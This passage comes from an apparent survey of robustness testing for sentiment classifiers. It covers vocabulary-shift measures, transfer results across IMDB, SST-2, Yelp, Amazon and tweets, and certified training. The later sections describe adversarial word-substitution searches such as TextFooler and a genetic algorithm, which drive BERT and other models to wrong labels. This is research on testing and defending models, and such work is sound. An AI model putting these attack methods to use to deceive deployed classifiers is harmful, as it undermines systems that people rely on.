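### Measuring the change in vocabulary

A tester can measure how far the vocabulary has moved before running the classifier. The simplest measure is the share of unseen words. Let $V$ be the set of words for which the classifier has a weight or a vector, and $T$ the test text:

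$$u(T) = \frac{\text{number of words in } T \text{ that are not in } V}{\text{number of words in } T}$$

The invented restaurant review from earlier, "We came here on a wet Sunday. The noodles were superb and the waiter was quick", has 16 words. If $V$ lacks "noodles" and "waiter", the share of missing words is 2/16, or 12.5%. If $V$ instead lacks "superb" and "quick", the share is the same, but the classifier loses both words that express an opinion. The share is therefore also worth computing for adjectives and adverbs alone.

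The share of unseen words is zero whenever every word has occurred in training, however rarely. A divergence between word distributions also registers changes in frequency. Write $P(w)$ for the proportion of training words that are $w$, $Q(w)$ for the proportion of test words, and $M$ for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

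where a word with a proportion of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. Suppose the training text contains only "film" (80%) and "meal" (20%), and the test text has the same words in the opposite proportions. No word is unseen, but $M$ is 0.5 for both words, and each sum comes to $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$, so the divergence is 0.28. If the test text replaced "film" with a new word and kept the proportions equal, so that training was half "film" and half "good" and the test half "waiter" and half "good", the divergence would be 0.5.

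Unlike the drift score of Chang and colleagues, this measure stays finite when a word is unseen, so the tester doesn't first have to assign that word a small probability. Its drawback is that even two samples from the same source have a divergence above zero, because their rare words always differ slightly. The divergence between two halves of the IMDB test set gives a baseline, as long as all the samples are the same size.

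Neither measure recognises synonyms. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, a benchmark that tests models on texts from other sources, computed the overlap in words and added a measure of meaning, the maximum mean discrepancy. They passed equal numbers of training and test sentences through a model such as RoBERTa, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and compared the representations with a similarity function $k$. For $m$ training sentences $x_i$ and $n$ test sentences $y_j$,

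$$MMD^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 within the sources and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy falls further as the shift grows. But their main illustration compares sentiment classification with judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and those tasks differ in much more than the size of the shift.

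Like the drift score, all of these measures ignore labels, so they can't detect that "predictable" has become a compliment.

### Unseen words and word fragments

A word-count classifier has no weight for an unseen word and leaves it out of the sum. If "scrumptious" is the only expression of opinion in a restaurant review and never occurred in training, the score depends entirely on shortcuts such as "minutes". The Bi-LSTM of Kaushik and colleagues, which replaces every rare word with the same placeholder, does not do much better. Training fits one set of numbers to thousands of different rare words, many of them presumably names, so the numbers used for "scrumptious" reflect only what those words had in common.

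Pretrained word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe reduce this problem. Each vector is a list of numbers representing one word. The vectors are computed from very large collections of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A network trained on these vectors can process "scrumptious" somewhat like "delicious", even if only "delicious" appears in the IMDB reviews.

BERT's tokenizer splits a word that isn't in its vocabulary into pieces from a fixed list. It takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the remainder, down to single letters if necessary. "Unputdownable", which people say of a gripping novel, might become "un", "put", "down" and "able". These pieces preserve the spelling but don't convey praise, and "un" and "down" may well have occurred more often in complaints. BERT can still get the sentiment right if the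 word appeared in its general training text or if the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. Splitting doesn't help with "predictable", which is already in the vocabulary but means something different in a review of an oven than in a review of a film.

### From full reviews to single sentences

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran the standard experiment on moving between full reviews and sentences in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained ten models on IMDB and tested each on IMDB and SST-2, then repeated the experiment with SST-2 as the training set. Both datasets are about films, so the change is mainly in length and style, from several paragraphs by an amateur to one compressed sentence by a critic.

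Six of the models take word vectors from word2vec or GloVe and combine them using an average, an LSTM, or a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. The RoBERTa model is the large version. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Model | IMDB to IMDB | IMDB to SST-2 | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
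| Average, word2vec | 84.8 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 76.4 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| Average, GloVe | 83.5 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 82.1 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 91.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

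The models' accuracy on IMDB gives little indication of how they compare on SST-2. The LSTM with GloVe vectors is only half a point behind BERT Base on IMDB but 7.7 points behind on SST-2. The LSTM with word2vec vectors beats plain word counts by four points on IMDB but loses to them by almost fifteen on SST-2, even though it has a vector for nearly every word.

In-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on other datasets better when the models all belong to one family. Yuan and colleagues varied the size, training length, number of training examples and number of adjustable parameters within a single model family, and found a roughly linear relation between the two accuracies for all their sentiment datasets. The slope was below one, so each point gained in-distribution came with a gain of less than a point on the other datasets.

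Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained transformers lose less accuracy than older models when the text changes. When trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, the three transformers lost between 3.4 and 4.3 points, and the other seven models lost between 6.1 and 26.3. The results were less consistent when the models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB. The convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 3.8 points, fewer than either version of BERT.

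The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. The word-count model scores only 80.6% on SST-2 even when trained on it, and training on IMDB instead lowers its accuracy by a further 2.3 points. By the same calculation, BERT Base loses 4.3 points, RoBERTa 4.6 and the LSTM with word2vec vectors 23.8. Part of the word-count model's apparent fragility is therefore its weakness on short sentences, and the transformers lose slightly more than it does from training on the wrong source. Whether the transformers lose less than the word-count model thus depends on the baseline, but they remain much more accurate in absolute terms, which is probably what a user cares about.

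The paper leaves open why general training helps. The amount of text cannot be the whole answer, since BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe on roughly 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text matters, and that learning to fill in hidden words may itself help. As evidence for variety, they cite RoBERTa, which had more general training than BERT Large and beat it by 2.4 points on SST-2 after both were trained on IMDB. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

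They found that using a larger model did not reduce the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. BERT Base and BERT Large both lost 4.3 points when trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, and Large lost more than Base when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB. Large was still about a point more accurate than Base on the unfamiliar reviews in both cases, so the finding is no reason to prefer the smaller model.

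Their remaining conclusion is that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, can reduce robustness. When they trained models to answer questions about CNN's articles and tested them on the Daily Mail's, DistilBERT (a distilled BERT) lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6. But both models gained when trained on the Daily Mail and tested on CNN, DistilBERT by 7.2 points and BERT Base by 3.6, so the Daily Mail questions may be harder. And when they trained DistilBERT on reviews of American restaurants, it did about two points better on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones. Yang and colleagues later trained both models on SST-2 and averaged the results over four sets of longer reviews. DistilBERT fell from 91.2% to 87.1% and BERT Base from 92.9% to 89.4%, so DistilBERT's drop was about half a point larger. A tester who wants to save money with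 a distilled model should check it on the target text, but need not expect a severe loss of accuracy.

Keeping the pretrained part of a model fixed may be riskier. Li and colleagues trained an LSTM on top of a fixed BERT model, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% on IMDB to 73.6% on Rotten Tomatoes sentences. This was a student project and they did not repeat their runs, so the ten-point drop is only weak evidence.

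### Whether a classifier can flag unfamiliar text

A classifier that fails on unfamiliar text would do less harm if it also reported low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on SST-2 do this. They took the probability of the predicted label as the model's confidence and set a threshold that flagged 95% of the foreign texts, which included newsgroup posts and picture captions. They then measured the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary film sentences that were also flagged. Flagging at random would give a rate of 95%.

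The word-count model averaged 88.4%, and its rate was 100% on three of the five foreign sources, which means it was more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews. BERT Large had the lowest average, 30.5%, but even at that rate nearly a third of ordinary reviews would go to a human for checking. RoBERTa averaged 43.0%, although it was the most accurate model on SST-2 and IMDB. None of the foreign texts were reviews, and a restaurant review would probably be harder to flag because it is full of familiar praise and complaint.

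### From films to products, restaurants and tweets

Kaushik and colleagues tested IMDB-trained classifiers on text from other sources, including Amazon reviews and tweets. Five classifiers trained on 3,400 unedited reviews did worse in almost every case than classifiers trained partly on revised reviews. The Amazon reviews came from six categories: beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software. The tweets came from the development portion of SemEval-2017, because the test portion was not public.

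| Classifier | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 | 78.0 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| ELMo | 82.4 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 79.3 |

BERT lost 4.9 points on Yelp, 10.2 on Amazon and 10.9 on Twitter. The Bi-LSTM lost only 2.4 on Yelp but 25.1 on Twitter. Its 55.3% score on Twitter looks close to guessing, but Kaushik and colleagues don't give the proportions of positive and negative tweets or explain how they handled neutral ones, so the score from guessing is unknown.

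The differences between classifiers fit the explanation based on unseen words. BERT and ELMo did best on tweets, and they are the only two that can build a representation of a new word from its parts (ELMo uses its letters). But they are also the only two with general training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

All five classifiers did best on Yelp, worse on Amazon and worst on Twitter. This order does not match how similar the datasets are in meaning to IMDB. Yuan and colleagues measured that similarity by averaging the sentence representations of each dataset and comparing the averages, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. The tweets were the most similar to IMDB, at 47.0, followed by Yelp at 39.9 and Amazon at 36.7.

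Ranking the three sources by length does match their ranking by accuracy, with the averages above being 132 words for Yelp reviews, 55 for Amazon reviews and 20 for tweets. Three sources are too few to establish that length is the cause, and Kaushik and colleagues used a different selection of Amazon reviews. Still, a large drop in accuracy on tweets may not be due entirely to vocabulary. A useful control would be to test the classifier on a few hundred single sentences from IMDB reviews, labeled by people who saw only the sentence. If accuracy is low on those too, much of the drop is due to length.

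After the same training on 3,400 reviews, the SVM scored 54.3% on the crowd's revised reviews, well below its accuracy on Yelp or Amazon, while BERT scored 86.1%, above its accuracy on all three other sources. Reversing a few words hurt the SVM more than changing the subject did, but hurt BERT less, so neither test can replace the other.

### The dispute over which test sets to use

Yuan and colleagues argue that most such tests are too easy. They surveyed earlier work and found that researchers had mostly chosen datasets by popularity or convenience. Their main example of a bad pair is IMDB and SST. Both are about films, and their similarity score of 84.6 is among the highest of any two datasets, so training on one and testing on the other barely tests how a classifier handles unfamiliar text.

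They propose three rules instead. The training set should be large and varied, the test sets should come from different sources with dissimilar meaning, and researchers should prefer test sets on which a trained model does badly. For sentiment, they therefore chose to train on Amazon reviews and test on SST, SemEval tweets and DynaSent, a collection that includes sentences people wrote to mislead a model. T5, a large transformer, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on the tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent. It scored 92.7% on IMDB, which they dropped as too easy.

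The results in *GLUE-X* support part of the complaint. Yang and colleagues trained 19 models on SST-2 and tested them on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. People given instructions and a few SST-2 examples labeled 1,000 texts from each source and averaged 92.4%. Seven models did better, and the best, a transformer called ELECTRA-large, reached 94.7%. However, no model matched the people's average across all eight language tasks in the benchmark. Sentiment in reviews is evidently one of the easier tasks to transfer between sources, and these test sets leave little room to distinguish good models. Part of the remaining error may be in the labels, since readers can't always infer a star rating from the text.

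The RoBERTa model described in the background section did almost exactly as well on Yelp as on IMDB but lost over six points on SST-2, even though SST-2 is far closer to IMDB than Yelp is by the similarity score. Averaged sentence representations capture what texts are about, which seems to matter less here than how they are written.

Choosing the test sets on which one model did worst also lowers a benchmark's average by construction, so a low average is not evidence that models in general cope badly with new text. Gardner and colleagues kept model predictions from their annotators for much the same reason. Yuan and colleagues discarded their IMDB result as too easy, but the IMDB test set had no neutral texts, whereas the tweets and SST sentences included some. In their data, a neutral Amazon review is one with three stars, which often mixes praise and complaint, while a neutral tweet may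 express no opinion at all. This change in what "neutral" means could explain some of the forty-point fall on tweets, and it would not affect a classifier with two labels.

Someone who will run the classifier on Yelp reviews should test it on Yelp reviews, even if they are easy. Tweets and short sentences are more useful than Yelp for comparing training methods, because they give the methods more room to differ.

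### Prompted models and newer texts

Yuan and colleagues also tried prompting models that had no sentiment-specific training. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, given only instructions, scored 85.6% on the Amazon reviews, five points below the fine-tuned T5. It scored slightly higher than T5 on SST (77.0%) and much higher on the tweets (68.3%) and DynaSent (74.5%). A model that has not adapted to one source is less affected when the source changes, although GPT-3.5-turbo's general training may have included the test texts.

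GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and models have improved so much since then that its scores are mainly of historical interest. Later evaluations have often reused the same texts. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still singles out BOSS as a notable effort. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing the safety and security of language models, uses 9,592 sentences made from SST-2 by changing words and style, for example "do" to "doth". These sentences test whether a model can handle odd style, but they are probably not new to it in other ways, since SST-2 is old and public. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges this difficulty by listing as an assumption that its test sets lie outside the models' training distribution.

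Yuan and colleagues point out that only text newer than such a model's training data is sure to represent a shift. New reviews are also useful for testing an ordinary IMDB classifier. The original reviews date from 2011 at the latest, so they cover no later films and contain none of the slang that reviewers have picked up since. A tester can collect recent IMDB reviews, apply the original cut-offs of 4 and 7 stars and the limit of 30 reviews per film, and match the old test set for length. Subject, length and labelling then stay nearly the same while names and usage change, so this test comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary than switching to Yelp or Twitter does.

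Reviews in another language are the extreme case of unfamiliar vocabulary. A word-count classifier trained on English has seen almost none of the words in a German review except names, so it would base any prediction on the actors and directors mentioned. The tester can translate the reviews first, which adds translation errors to the measured drop, or fine-tune a model pretrained on both languages. Doing both on the same reviews helps because if a review is misclassified only when translated, the translation probably lost the reviewer's opinion.

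## Testing with synonyms and misspellings that keep the meaning

Replacing words in an IMDB review with synonyms or misspellings changes only the vocabulary, whereas moving a classifier from film reviews to tweets also changes the subject and length. Even a short review has more possible rewordings than anyone could try, so tests of this kind usually search for the ones most likely to cause an error. The resulting accuracy is close to the worst case, and it can be very low even for a classifier that handles ordinary variation in writing well.

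### The test as a search

A word-substitution attack automatically searches for replacement words that should keep a review's meaning but change the classifier's label. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that implements many published attacks, describes each by its goal (usually to produce any wrong label), the transformation that proposes new words, the constraints that rule some of them out, and the search method.

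Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The acting was superb and the ending was clever" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The tester lists the allowed replacements, perhaps "excellent" and "splendid" for "superb", and "smart" and "ingenious" for "clever". Then the search ranks the positions. One way is to delete each word in turn and record how far the probability $p$ of the correct label falls:

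$$I_i = p(x) - p(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.60 without "superb" and 0.75 without "clever". The words' importance scores are then 0.30 and 0.15, so the search starts with "superb". Replacing it with "excellent" lowers the probability to 0.85, and replacing it with "splendid" lowers it to 0.65. Neither changes the label, so the search keeps "splendid", which lowers the probability more, and moves on to "clever". Replacing "clever" with "ingenious" then lowers the probability to 0.45, so the classifier labels the review negative and the search stops. The search fails if it runs out of words or reaches a limit on the number of changes before the label changes.

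Attacked accuracy is the share of test reviews that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the search. Many papers instead report the success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled reviews that the search managed to flip:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

A search can miss an allowed rewording that the classifier would get wrong, so attacked accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

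### The two standard tests on IMDB

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to reword reviews. It creates 60 versions of a review and scores each by the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. To make a new version, it picks two existing ones, favouring high scores, takes each word at random from one or the other, and then replaces one more word. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

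Alzantot and colleagues used word vectors to find replacements. Ordinary vectors would risk replacing a word with its opposite, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. They therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. For each word, they took the eight nearest words, dropped any beyond a set distance, and kept the four that a language model rated as fitting best with the surrounding text.

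*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019; not the team behind *CoBA*) introduced TextFooler, which works much like the example with "superb". It goes through the words once, in order of importance. For each word, it considers up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and drops any that are a different part of speech. It also uses a separate network that compares sentences to drop any that make the whole text too unlike the original. If several of the remaining candidates flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

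| | Alzantot and colleagues | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each word | Up to 8, cut to 4 by a language model | Up to 50, cut by part of speech and sentence similarity |
| Limit on changes | 20% of the words | None |
| Search | 60 versions, up to 20 rounds | One pass, most important words first |
| Length of reviews | Cut to 100 words | 215 words on average |

The table below gives the reported results. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 reviews that their classifier had labelled correctly and succeeded on 97% of them. The attacked accuracy in the first row is therefore an estimate based on that success rate and the classifier's overall accuracy of 90%.

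| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM | 90 | about 3 | 14.7 |
| TextFooler | Convolutional | 89.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| TextFooler | LSTM | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

TextFooler changed only about eight words per review to make the convolutional network misclassify every one, and about 13 to reduce BERT's accuracy to 13.6%. These classifiers date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are not estimates for larger models fine-tuned since.

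Most of the accuracy loss comes from choosing which words to replace. Jin and colleagues also replaced the same share of words at random positions in single-sentence film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, whereas the full search lowered it to 11.5%. The random version is probably closer to what a deployed classifier would encounter from people who aren't trying to fool it, but even there TextFooler chose the replacement words to cause errors.

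Reworded reviews that fool one classifier usually don't fool another. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the IMDB rewordings that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly labelled 85.1% of those that had fooled BERT. A tester therefore can't expect rewordings made for one classifier to show the worst case for another. The result is also some evidence that the rewordings keep their sentiment. If most of them had reversed it, the other classifiers' labels should have matched the original ones far less often.

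### Why long reviews are exposed

If 20 words in a review have five alternatives each, there are six options for each word, counting the original. The review then has $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and a classifier that labelled a million per second would need 116 years to label them all. Real reviews can have far more versions. Under the rules used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB review had $10^{31}$ versions, roughly the number produced by 40 words with five alternatives each, and the maximum was $10^{271}$.

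Long reviews are also vulnerable because many small changes can have a large combined effect, even if none of them looks suspicious. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, and the worst allowed synonym for a typical word lowers the total by 0.1. Replacing five words lowers the total by only 0.5, but replacing 40 lowers it by 4.0, more than twice the weight of "fantastic" (1.638) in the classifier described earlier.

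Longer reviews contain more evidence that an attack must overcome. To fool BERT, TextFooler changed about 13 words in an IMDB review, compared with about three in a typical 20-word film sentence. However, a reader is less likely to notice the changes in the review, where they affect about a sixteenth of the words rather than a sixth. Alzantot and colleagues also attribute their lower success rate on language inference, 70%, to short texts, because they could change only one sentence of about nine words.

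### Bounding the worst case

For some classifiers, a tester can find the worst case without trying every version of a review. For example, a classifier might label the three-word review "superb funny film" positive if the weights of its words, invented for this example, add up to more than zero.

| Original word | Allowed replacements |
|---|---|
| superb (1.6) | excellent (1.4), fine (0.5) |
| funny (0.9) | amusing (0.4), comical (0.1) |
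| film (0.1) | movie (−0.2), picture (0.3) |

The original adds up to 2.6, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions. Because the classifier simply adds one weight per word, the lowest total comes from taking the lowest weight at each position. That gives "fine comical movie", with a total of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4. This is above zero, so all 27 versions come out as positive. In general, if $S_i$ is the set of allowed words at position $i$, including the original, and $\theta_w$ is the weight of word $w$, the lowest total is

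$$s_{\min} = \sum_i \min_{w \in S_i} \theta_w$$

For the review with 20 replaceable words, the tester has to look up 120 weights instead of computing totals for 3.7 quadrillion versions. If "comical" had a weight of −0.4, the lowest total would be −0.1, and the classifier would get the rewording "fine comical movie" wrong.

In a neural network the effect of one word depends on the others, so choosing the worst word separately at each position may not give the worst review. Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which came from research on images. Each word enters the network as a vector. For every number in that vector, the method finds the smallest and largest values among the allowed words. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating an interval that must contain each intermediate result. If a layer computes $z = b + \sum_j a_j x_j$ and each input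 $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then $z$ lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

$$\mu = b + \sum_j a_j \frac{l_j + u_j}{2}, \qquad r = \sum_j |a_j| \frac{u_j - l_j}{2}$$

In the three-word example, the inputs are the word weights, which range from 0.5 to 1.6, 0.1 to 0.9, and −0.2 to 0.3. Every $a_j$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so $\mu$ is 1.6 and $r$ is 1.2. The total therefore lies between 0.4 and 2.8, with the same lower end as before.

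With more layers, the intervals can become wider than they need to be. Suppose two intermediate results are either both 1 or both 3, depending on the word chosen, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the method subtracts one interval of 1 to 3 from another and gets −2 to 2, because it treats the two results as if they could vary independently.

If the final interval lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary between the labels, the tester has a proof that no allowed rewording can make the classifier wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews with such a proof. A review without one may still be safe, since the interval may just be too wide. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between two numbers that a tester can measure:

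$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{attacked accuracy}$$

### Certified training on IMDB

Networks trained in the usual way have intervals too wide to prove much. Jia and colleagues therefore made the intervals part of the training. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. They reduced a mixture of the ordinary loss and the largest loss that the intervals allow:

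$$(1-\kappa)\,\text{ordinary loss} + \kappa\,\text{upper bound on the loss}$$

A larger $\kappa$ gives the worst case more weight. They also trained classifiers on data augmented with four random rewordings of each review, and ran a version of the genetic search against all the classifiers on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The search could replace every word that had a permitted synonym, with no 20% limit. The figures are percentages. The "word average" classifier averages the word vectors and passes the result through a small network.

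| Training | Classifier | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Word average | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Random rewordings added | Word average | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Random rewordings added | Convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Random rewordings added | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Word average | 70.5 | 68.9 |
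| Certified | Convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

For the convolutional network with certified training, the worst-case accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better search could lower the attacked accuracy by at most 0.8 points. For the network trained on random rewordings, the worst-case accuracy could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

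Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%, below the 88% or so that Maas and colleagues got from word counts in 2011. Whether the guarantee is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how likely people are to choose words to fool the classifier. A firm sorting ordinary film reviews would probably be better off with the more accurate network, but a site where people deliberately disguise their posts might prefer the guarantee.

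Researchers have since reported higher certified accuracies. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 76.45% on IMDB. It also reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3%. They train the network to reduce a limit $M_{ij}$ on how fast output $i$ can change with input $j$. If replacements change the inputs by amounts $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. In *S-GBT* (2026), Bouri, Erradi and Saoud also limit how fast the output's rate of change can vary, which should help when the replacements are further apart.

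It is hard to know how much of the rise to 84.3% is real progress. Bouri and Saoud report a result about 16.7% above interval bounds. That implies a baseline of about 68% if they mean percentage points, or 72% if they mean a relative gain, and both are below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported. The classifiers or the lists of allowed words presumably differ. A shorter list makes any classifier easier to certify, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its list. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified methods assume the tester knows which synonyms an attacker will use, but their own proof also covers a fixed list, made up of each word's nearest neighbours. It doesn't cover replacing "superb" with "top-notch" if "top-notch" isn't on the list for "superb".

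### Whether the replacements keep the meaning

The main objection to these tests is that many of the replacements aren't really synonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined rewordings from both TextFooler and the genetic search. In one sentence, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". In another, "Great character interaction" had become "Gargantuan character interaction". Because these changes alter the meaning, a negative label on either sentence is weaker evidence that a classifier lacks robustness.

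Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the rewordings preserved the meaning. They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid test. TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28 across three datasets and 3.41 on IMDB, while the genetic search averaged 2.70 on IMDB. According to a grammar checker, TextFooler introduced errors in 52.8% of its IMDB rewordings, including kinds that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

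Alzantot and colleagues got a more favourable result when they asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 reworded reviews. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. People scored a similar 94.3% on unedited IMDB reviews in Gardner and colleagues' contrast-set experiment, though the people and reviews were different. Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement between the labels people gave to original and reworded texts, but they used single sentences, not IMDB reviews.

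These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Replacing "superb" with "decent" changes the meaning but not the correct label. A sentiment classifier only has to predict the label, so the 92.3% is more relevant than the low ratings for meaning. If people still recognise nearly all the reworded reviews as positive or negative, changed sentiment can't explain a 97% success rate.

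The complaint that the rewordings read badly is harder to answer. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) includes an IMDB review that advises sleepless readers to "pop in this movie". The genetic search changed this to "dad in this movie". Readers rated the result 1.5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. A person's rewording of the same review scored 4.3 and flipped the classifier's label, so natural rewordings can cause errors too. But errors on text that nobody would write don't help much in predicting how the classifier will behave in use.

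Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words, up from the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues report. They also raised the minimum similarity between the whole texts to 0.98 and added the grammar checker. On IMDB, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. For a classifier with an original accuracy of 90.9%, these success rates correspond to accuracies under attack of about 14% and 78%.

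The limit on word similarity has the largest effect on the success rate. Removing it raised the rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the limit on text similarity and 15.0% without the grammar checker. A strict limit on word similarity removes good synonyms along with bad ones, so part of the drop from 85.0% to 13.9% reflects a smaller choice of words. The strict test probably misses some fair failures, while the loose test counts some unfair ones. To narrow the gap, a tester can have people label a sample of the successful rewordings without seeing the originals. If they confirm the original label for 90% of the sample, the loose success rate of 85% falls only to about 77%.

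The rules also matter when comparing search methods. Jin and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.7% for TextFooler against an LSTM on IMDB and 97.0% for the genetic search, but TextFooler scored higher because its rules were more lenient. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules against BERT on single film sentences, the genetic search did slightly better under both the loose rules (95.0% against 91.1%) and the strict ones (12.0% against 10.6%). TextFooler's search is much faster, however. Under the loose rules it needed 77 queries per sentence, while the genetic search needed over 3,000.

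Results can also differ between software versions of the same attack. The original genetic search could replace the same word several times, and each replacement might move further from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues found that if neighbouring words counted as interchangeable, and their neighbours as well, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would form a single group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed only one replacement per position, chosen from the neighbours of the original word. *TextAttack* also forbids repeated changes in its version of the genetic search, so its results may not match those of Alzantot and colleagues.

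### Close neighbours of the test reviews

Even a proof covers only the reviews the tester started from. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) extended testing to similar sentences. They began with a sentence from SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts, and used a language model to replace a few words with others that sounded natural, even if this changed the meaning. They then swapped a single word in the new sentence for a listed synonym, such as "film" for "movie", and checked whether the swap changed the classifier's label.

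One example compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease". A word-average classifier with certified training labelled this sentence correctly. But after "grease" was changed to "musicals", replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" moved the prediction from 60% negative to 67% positive.

Zhang and colleagues compared this test with the genetic search. The figures are success rates in percent. The double perturbation could change up to six words before the synonym swap, but it needed fewer than two on average.

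| Classifier | Training | Genetic search | Double perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | Ordinary | 57.0 | 99.7 |
| Word average | Certified | 28.0 | 88.4 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 62.0 | 99.8 |
| Convolutional | Certified | 23.0 | 96.0 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 60.0 | 99.5 |
| LSTM | Certified | 24.0 | 77.5 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 41.0 | 98.7 |

Certified training cut the genetic search's success rate against the convolutional network from 62.0% to 23.0%, but 96.0% of the test sentences still had a vulnerable sentence close by. The classifier evidently does not treat listed synonyms alike in general.

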